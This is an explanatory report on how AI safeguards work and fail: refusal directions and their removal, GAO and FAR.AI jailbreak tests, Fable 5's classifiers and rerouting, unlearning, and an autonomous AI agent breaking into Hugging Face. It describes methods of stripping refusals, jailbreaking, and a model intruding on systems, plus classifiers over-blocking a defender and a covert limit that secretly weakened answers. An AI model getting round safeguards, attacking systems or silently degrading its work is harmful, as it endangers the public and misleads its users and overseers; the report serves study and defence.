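This experiment is the clearest evidence that a model's refusals are separate from the information it contains. The edit added no information about weapons or hacking, so the models' later answers on those subjects came from information they already contained. The experiment doesn't show that every answer was correct, which is why the tests in the previous section measure accuracy as well as compliance.

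### Whether newer training goes deeper

The single-direction account from 2024 turned out to be too simple. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts refusals into 11 groups by reason, including safety, the model's lack of an ability, and unclear requests. Each group has its own direction, and directions for similar reasons lie closer together. Removing the directions one at a time left several components of refusal in place. But pushing activations along any of these directions had much the same effect of increasing refusals overall, including refusals of harmless requests. Refusal therefore seems to have a shared core with variations for each kind of request, but is still compact enough to find and alter.

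Recognising harm also seems to be separate from refusing. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, found one internal direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether to refuse it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model's activations still marked the request as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that this signal persists throughout a reply and grows stronger as the harmful text gets longer. The signal hardly shows in the words the model is writing, but a simple classifier can read it when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn.

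This is encouraging for developers, because the model already contains the information it would need to stop halfway through a harmful answer. Ordinary refusal training apparently makes little use of that information after the first few words of the answer.

Some newer methods try to. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tests a method called Staged-Competence, which organises safety training into stages. The researchers took unsafe replies and compared how likely each token was before and after training:

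δ(t) = log p_unaligned(y_t | x, y_<t) − log p_aligned(y_t | x, y_<t)

A positive δ means the trained model is less likely to write that unsafe token. Between positions 20 and 100, where the effect of shallow training should have faded, the average δ was 3.3 with the baseline training and 9.0 with the new method. If these are natural logarithms, the baseline made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely, and the new method about 8,000 times less likely. Models trained with the new method were also more resistant to attacks that bypass the opening of a reply.

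If ordinary training had no effect after the first 20 tokens, the baseline figure would be close to zero. It instead corresponds to a factor of 27 per token, so "only a few tokens deep" overstates how shallow the training's effect is in these models, although their resistance was evidently too weak to rely on.

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, and instead trains a model to write an assessment of the request, commit to a decision, and then reply. The difference between the safety-trained model and its untrained counterpart is spread across the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. The results only partly support the paper's claim that this removes a single point of attack. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe accordingly, so its safety still depends heavily on the decision. They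 did find that the training made the reply itself somewhat safer, and the assessment lets the model consider a whole conversation before it answers.

Refusal also depends on the form of answer a prompt calls for. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) studies two models of about 8 billion parameters on hazard questions and reports that they are less likely to refuse when they must answer with a single letter. This helps testers measure a model's knowledge, but a rule about dangerous knowledge should not depend on whether the question is multiple choice.

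None of these methods removes knowledge. Staged-Competence makes harmful text much less likely, but the weights that could produce it remain available to anyone who can retrain the model, and resistance to prompts does not guarantee resistance to fine-tuning. The experiments require access to a model's internal numbers, which outside researchers have for open-weight models but generally not for ChatGPT or Claude. They therefore have to judge the companies' newest refusal training mostly by attacking the finished product.

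### The GAO tests

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested the four most used AI platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, without telling the companies (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Experts helped the investigators choose two scenarios, a bomb attack meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. The investigators randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario.

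All four platforms produced attack plans, each in less than 12 hours. Both bomb plans named a target and an exact date and time. The grid plans named specific substations, and one relied on a drone and the other on firearms. In every test the platform's safeguards denied requests, removed information or suspended the account, but investigators got round them with common techniques.

GAO then did research, surveilled the locations and interviewed experts to check whether the plans would work. *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (ABC News, 2026) reports that one of the experts was the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. GAO judged all four plans sufficient to prepare and carry out an attack, though they had flaws. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that investigators found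 roads in the wrong place in one case and high walls that would have blocked the view of the targets in another.

One company reviewed more than 300 of the prompts with GAO. According to Kevin Walsh, who directs the agency's IT and cybersecurity audits, a third led to benign answers, a third to refusals and a third to something less harmful than the request (FedScoop, *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, 2026). This breakdown leaves almost no room for harmful answers, yet GAO got its plan. Either rounding hid a handful of bad answers, or investigators assembled the plan partly from answers that looked benign individually. The second possibility would be more worrying because a refusal rate counted prompt by prompt would never reveal it.

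Each platform was tested once, and the safeguards failed in all four tests. This is enough to show that failures were not rare. If the tests were independent and all four platforms had the same chance of failing, that chance would have to be at least 47 percent for four failures in four tests to have a 5 percent probability (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). But one test per platform is too few to rank the companies. GAO also did not disclose which platform produced which plan, and the differences between scenarios would have made a comparison shaky even if it had.

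The results also don't identify which safeguard failed. A commercial chatbot combines refusal training with classifiers and account monitoring, and an investigator using it sees only their combined effect. An account suspension suggests that a safeguard outside the model detected a problem, but it didn't stop the investigator from getting the plan. The companies could perhaps work out from their logs whether better refusal training would have helped more than better monitoring.

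It is also uncertain how much the platforms added to public sources. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that the information wasn't new and says the benefit was speed, since plans that would otherwise take weeks or months could be made in hours. That is plausible, but measuring uplift properly would require giving a second group of investigators the same task with only a search engine, and using people with about as much experience as a likely attacker. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

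The companies did not dispute the main result. In a letter quoted by Mascaro, Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can extract harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it couldn't verify GAO's findings. Anthropic also objected to the comparison between models, according to FedScoop, and said it designs its safeguards assuming that any one of them can be defeated. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release.

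All four said they had improved their products since the tests. They may well have, but GAO, for good reason, published neither its prompts nor the plans, so outsiders can't rerun the tests to check. The tests show that the products had the capability and that people could get past the safeguards. They don't show that the companies concealed this, and Anthropic conceded the central point in its letter. A company would have a weaker defense against a charge of safety washing if it advertised that its chatbot won't help with an attack.

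### When anyone can remove the refusals

GAO's investigators had to get past the models' refusals through prompts. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can instead remove its refusals before using it, or download a copy with the refusals already removed. These copies are available on the same public sites as the originals. Removing refusals by editing the model's internal refusal mechanism is called "abliteration", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration".

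In a 2026 pilot, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, graded nearly 2,500 replies to requests for help with terrorism. The replies came from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Testers asked each question once, without a jailbreak. Two of the models were versions that other people had stripped of their refusals and published, and these complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests.

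Across the whole sample, models fully refused 57 percent of the time. In another 15 percent of replies, they warned that the request was dangerous and then supplied the material anyway. These replies fit poorly with the theory that a reply's opening words determine the rest of it. They also mean that a test will overstate a model's safety if it counts every reply that starts with a refusal as safe.

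When testers said they wanted to cause harm, models complied 17 percent of the time. When testers asked for the same thing but claimed to be researchers, models complied 42 percent of the time. Models can't check such claims, and Anthropic's letter to GAO describes the same weakness in a closed system. Refusals also varied by topic, perhaps because developers had trained the models mainly on the questions they expected. Models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security and autonomous operations.

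When the models were tested with their safeguards in place, the safest were Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, so open-weight models weren't all worse than closed ones. These rankings may change because the pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on Tech Against Terrorism's list.

Removing refusals gets harder as models grow, and it can damage the model, but size alone doesn't prevent attempts. In July 2026 Vadym Hadetskyi, Dario Pasquini and Artem Sorokin reported experiments in removing refusals from Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The same month, Moonshot released the weights of K2's successor, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. That is far too many for a home computer, but a company or criminal group with enough hardware could run a copy with the refusals removed and sell access to it.

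K3's refusals were limited to begin with. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the version that Moonshot ran on its own servers. K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated cyberattack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits. For a model like this, its capability without refusals matters most, and the safety gap tests measure that. Developers can run such a test before release, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it fine-tuned its gpt-oss models to be as dangerous as its researchers could make them.

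### What refusals are good for

Defenders of refusal training usually argue that it stops casual misuse and makes serious misuse take more effort. The first claim has decent support. In FAR.AI's tests, most of the Llama models refused nearly all direct biology requests until the researchers removed their safeguards. In Tech Against Terrorism's figures, models complied with 17 percent of openly malicious requests, while the two models stripped of their safeguards complied with nearly everything. A person who makes a dangerous request on impulse, and says why, will usually get nothing useful.

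Usually is not always. ABC News notes that gunmen have used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada, according to the authorities.

There is also indirect evidence that refusals hinder more determined users. In April 2026 a counterterrorism research centre funded by the Department of Homeland Security told the House Homeland Security Committee that extremists were increasingly turning to models without guardrails. They would have little reason to look for such models if ordinary chatbots gave them what they wanted. But this also suggests that refusals partly move misuse from one product to another, which makes them less useful as good open-weight models become easier to get.

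The effort that refusals add is harder to estimate. GAO's investigators needed less than a day per platform, using well-known techniques. That much effort might deter someone who is merely curious, but it is a small part of the work of preparing a bombing and seems unlikely to deter anyone willing to do the rest.

The extra effort needed to get past refusals may be more useful for giving the company a chance to notice misuse than for preventing it. Someone who has to rephrase a request dozens of times leaves many refused prompts on the company's servers, and GAO's tests set off safeguards in every case. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cyber operations by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals that the company's staff identified and disrupted over six months. Refusals hadn't kept any of them from using Claude, so the company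 had to find them by other means.

Nobody has published data on how many people with harmful plans give up after a refusal, which would settle most of this argument. Companies could start by reporting how often users who receive a refusal on a dangerous subject try again, and how often they eventually succeed. Those figures would still not count people who give up on the chatbot and download a model with its refusal training removed.

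## Classifiers that block, reroute or weaken answers

A classifier screens exchanges from outside the model, without changing the model's weights as refusal training does. When an exchange looks dangerous, the system can block the answer, send the request to a weaker model or make the answer worse. Anthropic did all three with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and published unusually detailed figures on how well they worked.

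### One request through Fable 5

Suppose on June 9, 2026, the day Fable 5 came out, someone on Claude's website describes a known web browser flaw and asks for a program that exploits it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two stages of screening for such requests. A probe, a small classifier that works on a model's activations, checks all traffic. This adds little computation because Fable already computes the activations. When the probe flags an exchange, a second classifier, itself a language model, examines the conversation. The system combines the two results to decide whether to block.

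Anthropic trained these classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges about hacking. It added variations that imitate the jailbreaks it worried about most, and then attacks generated by its own automated systems. It gave most of the weight to long tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, because it thinks these tasks make widespread abuse possible.

The request for a browser exploit should trigger both stages. On the website and in the apps, the system then passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, and shows the user a notice naming that model. Opus has its own safeguards and may also refuse. Programmers who reach Fable through the API, the interface that other software uses, receive a refusal with a category attached by default. The system sends their request to Opus only if they have set that up.

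Anthropic said in its launch post that the classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying Fable's abilities on a large scale to train a competing model). The company reported that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no fallback to Opus, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

Classifiers can also block a task partway through. ExploitBench tests how far a model gets in exploiting 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Fable's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. According to the launch post, the classifiers prevent Fable from making any progress on Anthropic's cyber tests. Both statements could be true if Fable spent the early turns on preparation that earned no credit. Still, three attempts went unflagged even though nobody was trying to evade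 the classifiers.

### What the reroute takes away

Anthropic first gave Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Its scores show what the underlying model can do, and comparing them with Opus 4.8's scores shows how much ability a user loses when rerouted to that model.

| Test | Mythos 5, without safeguards | Opus 4.8 |
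|---|---|---|
| Turning known Firefox crashes into a working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench, share of the steps towards a full exploit | 78% | 40% |
| Finding a new flaw in open-source software and gaining at least some control over memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

The loss depends heavily on the task. Rerouting cuts the success rate on Firefox exploits by a factor of ten, but it makes little difference to someone reproducing a flaw that others have already described. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. That is roughly right for Firefox exploits but wrong for the last row of the table. Anthropic concludes more narrowly that Fable 5 gives no uplift on cyber tasks *relative to Opus 4.8*, another Anthropic product that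 was already on sale.

The classifiers also do little outside the subjects they cover. Anthropic tested both models on single harmful requests from 16 areas of its usage policy, in seven languages. Mythos 5 gave a harmless response to 97.09 percent of them, and Fable 5, with its classifiers running, to 96.94 percent, a difference within the margin of error. For most kinds of harm, Fable apparently depends on the same refusal training as Mythos.

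Classifiers also cannot protect a stolen model. Anthropic believes that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups develop chemical or biological weapons. It also thinks that a determined, sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of gaining those abilities, for example by stealing the weights, though it doubts that such attackers are prioritizing this. A thief would have the equivalent of Mythos without a classifier. If it worked, removing the dangerous knowledge from the weights would protect against this.

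Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were again one model, with classifiers added to Fable, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Anthropic kept this design for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026.

### The safety margin and its price

A classifier typically produces a score, and the company chooses the threshold at which the system blocks. In an invented example, 100 of a million requests are dangerous. With a high threshold, the classifier might catch 90 of them and block 0.1 percent of the harmless requests, or about 1,000. With a lower threshold, it might catch 99 and block 3 percent of the harmless requests, or about 30,000. For each additional dangerous request it catches, it blocks about 3,200 more harmless ones. Every imperfect classifier involves a trade-off of this kind, and it is steep because dangerous requests are rare.

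With the lower threshold, the system also blocks requests that merely resemble dangerous ones, which gives the company a safety margin. This makes jailbreaks harder, because an attacker has to make a dangerous request look unrelated to the subject, not just harmless.

The margin also allows for the company's uncertainty about where the danger starts. Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons. With Fable 5, the company was no longer sure this was enough, so it rerouted most requests about biology and chemistry. One reason was a test in which models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Mythos-class models, which Anthropic had not trained for the task, did better than sophisticated models built for work on proteins. The same skill could help someone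 design a dangerous virus, and no classifier can separate the two uses by subject alone.

Anthropic admits the safeguards are "still stricter than would be ideal". Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to Opus.

The figure of less than 5 percent of sessions is an average over everyone who uses Fable, so it understates how often fallbacks affect some people. A person who wants help with a tax return may never see one, while a molecular biologist could see one in nearly every session. The figure also combines false alarms with correct ones. If one session in a thousand were dangerous and the classifiers caught all of those, then at a fallback rate of 5 percent, 49 of every 50 rerouted sessions would be harmless.

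The system card also reports that Fable 5 refused only 0.01 percent of harmless but sensitive requests in Anthropic's tests. But a harmless question that Opus answers instead presumably doesn't count as a refusal, so this number is a poor measure of how often the classifiers affect harmless requests.

Rerouting is less disruptive to users than refusing, since an answer from Opus is usually better than none. Anthropic also makes exceptions for people it has vetted. It planned to let a small number of life science researchers use the model without the biology safeguards, and it refers security professionals with dual-use work to Opus 4.8 under a verification programme.

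These safeguards also reduce users' privacy. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including that of business customers. It promises not to train models on this data and to log every time an employee looks at it. With a month of records, the company can detect an attack spread over many innocent-looking conversations, which a classifier that examines them one at a time would miss. The records also help it find and fix false alarms.

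### What testers found before the launch

The launch post reports that an external bug bounty, which offered outsiders money for breaking the safeguards, "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". According to Anthropic's system card, the bounty consisted of two competitions. The public one drew about 100,000 attempts, which the company estimates as "on the order of 1,000 hours" of effort, but participants were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5. Only a smaller private competition targeted Fable 5, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded.

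The estimate works out to 36 seconds per attempt, so many of the 100,000 were probably quick tries. Participants also couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, as a real attacker might. They found no universal jailbreak and two that worked on single tasks, both of them simple. Anthropic discloses all of this in the card, including a list of reasons to be cautious about the result. The launch post gives only the impressive number, and a reader would naturally assume it is about Fable.

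The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got further. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got Fable to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to complete several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably a whole one. They were still working on this when Fable came out. The institute warned against using these times to compare the strength of Fable's safeguards with that of others, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

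Another outside tester, which Anthropic does not name, found that Fable answered none of its harmful single questions about hacking, even when the tester used 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The institute got such answers with its own jailbreak after about an afternoon of work. Resistance to known jailbreaks is evidently a poor predictor of resistance to new ones developed by skilled people.

Several companies tested a version of Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable's. Trajectory Labs got it to exploit a flaw in Firefox, using an approach that took five days to adapt to the final safeguards. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get it to write ransomware and failed.

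Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a helpful-only version of an earlier model, Opus 4.7. The attacker could take up to 400 turns, start again after being blocked and split a task into smaller pieces. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73 percent of a set of short hacking tasks, Opus 4.8 to complete 57 percent and Fable 5 to complete 5 percent. Anthropic had chosen tasks that models weaker than Fable could usually do, so Fable probably failed because of the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. This is the best evidence that the new classifiers made a difference, but it comes from the company's own attacker, and most of the tasks were simple.

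Anthropic expects the safeguards to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts, and it wants any remaining jailbreak to be slow and expensive enough that its staff can notice and stop it. The results from the institute and Trajectory Labs roughly meet that standard for long tasks but not for single questions. Within weeks, the US government had acted against the model over a bypass.

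### What it costs to break a safeguard

Companies test their own products in different ways, so their results are hard to compare. In July 2026 FAR.AI, which also made the safety gap toolkit, ran the same attacks on the leading models of four companies. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from public sources, and had a program combine them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced tester put together another 500 by hand. The researchers tried the attacks on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the 72 requests in at least one of these five subjects.

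| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200, if one exists |

The expert found universal attacks with little searching, since about three-quarters of the hand-built attacks were universal against Grok 4.5 and nearly half were against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

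The costs for Grok and Gemini are what FAR.AI spent on queries, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues point out that this isn't quite what an attacker would pay. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten small variations on one idea are not ten separate weaknesses. They therefore also calculate the expected cost of finding the first one:

cost ≈ price per attempt × number of attacks tried before one succeeds × attempts per attack

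The imagined attacker tries each attack on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. The attacker then tests the remaining attacks on about 100 requests, enough to be reasonably sure they are reliable. The calculation also adjusts for near-duplicate attacks. By this method, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206 depending on the subject, and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro costs between $307 and $581.

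Those ranges leave out biology because no random attack was universal in that subject against any of the four models. Even the two companies with weak safeguards had apparently worked on protections for biology. That result is hard to reconcile with *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, which reports that a $58 attack on Grok drew out harmful information "across every domain we tested". The announcement also puts the cost of breaking Grok's safeguards on hacking at $24, while the method above gives $206. The models rank the same under both methods, but the dollar figures vary too much to be treated as prices.

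The $14,200 figure is calculated in another way. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, one can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such attacks would. An attacker who picks at random would then have to test more than 300 on average. The result is therefore a lower limit on average spending, although Timm and colleagues describe it as the least that an attacker would have to spend. If exactly 3 in 1,000 attacks worked, an attacker would still have a 26 percent chance of finding one that works within the first 100.

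The calculation includes the price of queries but almost nothing else an attacker would need. It assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and it leaves out skilled labour and any accounts the company closes during the attack. These omissions make an attack look cheaper than it would be for most people. But FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which it considers particularly effective against the best-defended models. And the estimate covers the cost of finding a jailbreak, not of reusing or copying one.

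FAR.AI presents its standard as a minimum, and Anthropic's own results show how low it is. Opus 4.8 also passed FAR.AI's test with no universal jailbreaks, yet Anthropic's automated attacker got it to complete 57 percent of the attacker's hacking tasks. Passing means common, ready-made attacks don't work, but failing is more informative because it means the company hasn't defended its model against attacks its competitors already stop.

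The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low, if anything. In a hand check of 600 answers, the automated graders had missed 24 percent of the successful jailbreaks and counted 2 percent of the failures as successes. FAR.AI didn't check whether the answers were correct or how much they would help an attacker. A cheap jailbreak of a mediocre model could matter less than an expensive one of a model as capable as Fable.

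The leaderboard also scores models only on harmful requests and doesn't count false alarms, so a model that blocked every chemistry question would do at least as well as one that could distinguish harmful questions from legitimate ones. Fable's safeguards block or reroute most chemistry questions. Its result is real, but Anthropic achieved part of it by making the model less useful to its users. FAR.AI tested Fable in the week of July 13, two weeks after the model returned from suspension, so the result may not describe the safeguards Fable had in June.

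The safeguards that held up have been in development since at least May 2025, when Anthropic put classifiers of this type on a model. OpenAI followed with layered defences that July. FAR.AI concludes that other companies could do the same because the methods are public. Until they do, a person whose request is blocked on Fable can try it on Grok.

### When the person blocked is the defender

False alarms usually cost someone time. In July 2026 they got in the way of a company that was dealing with a break-in.

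Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets, reported on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems, stolen credentials and moved through several of its internal networks over a weekend. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), earlier attackers had used AI for individual jobs such as writing phishing emails, but here an AI system carried out the whole intrusion. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that the attacker was one of its own models, which its researchers had been testing, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*.

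The agent had left a log of more than 17,000 events, and Hugging Face wanted AI models to help work out what the agent had done. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried leading commercial models, but the companies' guardrails blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable, so falling back from one to the other would not have helped.

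The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. The model did in hours what would usually have taken days, including separating real damage from decoys. Running it locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

The mistake is easy to understand given how the classifiers work. 10a Labs had found that Fable's safeguards detect risky words and also, once enough pieces of an operation appear together, its overall pattern. This helps against attackers who split up their requests, but a complete record of an attack contains all the pieces, so it can trigger the safeguards no matter who submits it.

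In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng draws broad conclusions from an incident in which a closed model carried out an attack, guardrails kept other closed models from helping with the defence, and an open model helped instead. He argues that open-weight models increase safety by making defence easier, and that companies should emphasise responsible use more than making the models themselves safe. He still thinks models should refuse some requests, such as those for help with clearly criminal acts.

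The incident supports part of Ng's argument, because it shows that classifiers can block a legitimate defender when it urgently needs help, and that an open-weight model is useful when they do. It doesn't show that open-weight models help defenders more than attackers, because an attacker can run GLM-5.2 too. Hugging Face did not draw Ng's conclusion. It wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

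It is also unclear how much harm the blocking did. Hugging Face doesn't report how long the workaround took, and it finished the analysis quickly. A company without the hardware or the staff to run a large model would have been worse off. Programmes that give vetted defenders fuller access could reduce the problem, but mainly for organisations that sign up before they need it.

### The limit that users could not see

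Unlike the restrictions described above, Fable's original limit on requests about building frontier language models was hidden from the users it affected. In the earlier cases, Hugging Face's staff knew that the models had refused their requests, and a biologist whom Fable reroutes gets a notice.

According to the original system card, as quoted in *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic could weaken the answers in three ways. It could change the user's prompt before the model processed it. It could use steering vectors, which push the model's activations in a chosen direction, as in the experiments on refusal. Or it could add a small set of extra weights trained for the purpose. The last two methods interfere with the model's own computation, while blocking or rerouting does not. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

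Anthropic said it limited this kind of work because Fable could help other developers build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit also affects people who would ignore the terms. Anthropic says it is still uncertain how severe the risk is, and reports in the same document that the model is not close to replacing the company's own researchers. This finding weakens the case for drastic measures, although a model can speed up research a good deal without replacing anyone.

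Those reasons explain the limit but not why it is secret. One technical argument for secrecy is that a visible block gives attackers feedback. They can change an attack until the block stops appearing, and software can automate this. A slightly worse answer gives them much less feedback. But that argument applies more strongly to biological weapons, where Anthropic chose a visible fallback.

The policy analyst Dean Ball called the hidden limit "shockingly hostile". Others objected to any limit, visible or not, on work that might compete with Anthropic's. *Behold Mythos!* compares such a limit to Microsoft forbidding programmers to use Windows to build a rival. Anthropic cited safety as its reason, but the limit also protected its business, and outsiders could not tell how much each motive had counted. This resembles Lizka Vaintrob's original complaint about companies that say "safety" and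 mean something else as well.

The launch post made matters worse by leaving out the fourth subject. It listed only the three subjects with visible fallbacks and promised that users would be told whenever a fallback occurred, so anyone who relied on it would have been misled.

Anthropic quickly reversed the policy. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised in a statement to Wired, quoted by Willison, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". By June 11 the limit had become an ordinary fallback to Opus, with a notice. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the whole category. Anthropic also rewrote the system card. The card's list of changes mentions an earlier version, but the original wording now survives mainly in copies made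 by others, such as the one in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Hidden weakening is a particular problem for anyone who tests models from outside. Suppose that a model succeeds at a share s of tasks at full strength and a share w when weakened, and that a share f of the tasks in a test trigger the limit. The tester then measures

m = (1 − f) × s + f × w

Suppose a model scores s = 0.8 at full strength and w = 0.5 when its answers are weakened, and a classifier weakens its answers on a fraction f = 0.4 of tasks. Its average score is then 0.68. If notices mark the weakened answers, the tester can set those tasks aside and find a score of 0.8 on the rest. Without notices, the tester sees only 0.68, the same score a somewhat weaker model would get.

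A tester with access to the unrestricted model could compare it with the restricted one, but would need about 200 tasks on each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of this size by the usual statistical standard. Independent testers who buy access like any other customer can't get the unrestricted model. Testers whom Anthropic invites can receive versions with fewer safeguards, so the limit may not have affected their results, but the public would then have to rely on testers chosen by the company.

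The distortion would also be largest in the tests that matter most. In a general test, f would be close to zero, but it could be close to one in a test of whether a model can speed up AI development, which is the ability Anthropic was originally worried about.

If a company secretly spoiled its model's answers about weapons, tests of its safeguards would also be less accurate. FAR.AI's graders check whether an answer is detailed, relevant and complete, but not whether it is correct, so they could count a useless answer as a successful jailbreak. The measured compliance rate would then be too high and the measured capability too low, and a tester who multiplied the two could not tell whether the result was too high or too low.

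## Unlearning: trying to delete knowledge after training

Refusals and classifiers leave a model's dangerous knowledge in its weights. Unlearning tries to delete that knowledge, so that someone who got past every other safeguard, or stole the weights, would find nothing useful. A developer could instead train a new model without the dangerous material, but training a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026). Unlearning is far cheaper. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026), each run took only 10 to 15 minutes on models of 3 billion to 32 billion parameters.

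### The usual method

The developer collects two sets of text. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, such as papers on making viruses more transmissible. The retain set contains examples of what it should keep, such as encyclopedia articles. The developer then trains the model to do worse on the forget set without doing worse on the retain set. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey from July 2026, writes the usual objective as

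minimise over θ: L_retain(θ) − λ × L_forget(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, L is the loss (how badly the model predicts a set of text), and λ sets how strongly to favour forgetting. Ordinary training lowers the loss, but the minus sign makes this training raise it on the forget set.

The simplest version often ruins the model. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the loss is −log p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. Training to raise this loss can therefore keep making the forget set less likely long after the model has stopped producing it, which damages the model's other abilities. A popular alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), pushes less as the forget set becomes less likely.

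NPO has its own weakness, which the survey calls the squeezing effect. A model's probabilities must add up to one, so making one sentence less likely makes others more likely, and these are often paraphrases. The model may stop giving a dangerous answer in its original wording but still give it in different words.

As with refusal training, blocking the knowledge satisfies the objective just as well as erasing it.

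### RMU and the WMDP test

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both a well-known unlearning method and the hazard test that FAR.AI later used to measure the safety gap. Writing the questions cost more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. To avoid publishing dangerous information, the writers asked about knowledge that leads up to, borders on or forms part of dangerous knowledge. The first version of the test had 4,157 questions, and the final version has 3,668.

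The experts had also rejected 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Li and colleagues kept these as a private test and found that unlearning lowered scores on the private and public questions by similar amounts. This is good evidence that the public questions can stand in for more dangerous ones. Li and colleagues consider a low score more informative than a high one, because a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan.

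Their method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), acts on the model's activations and not on its answers:

1. Make a copy of the model and leave it unchanged for reference.
2. Choose one layer of the model and pick a random direction, u, among the possible activations there. Keep the same direction throughout.
3. Run text from the forget set through the model, and penalise it according to how far the activations for each token are from c·u, where c is a number that sets how large they should be.
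4. Run text from the retain set through both models, and penalise any difference between their activations.
5. Add the two penalties together and adjust the weights in the chosen layer and the two layers before it to reduce the total.

Written as a formula, the total is

L = average over forget tokens of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² + α × average over retain tokens of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²

M(t) is the model's activations at token t, M₀(t) is the unchanged copy's, and α sets the importance of keeping other abilities. After this training, a question about dangerous virology produces large activations pointing in an arbitrary direction. The later layers still have their original weights, but they can't process these activations properly.

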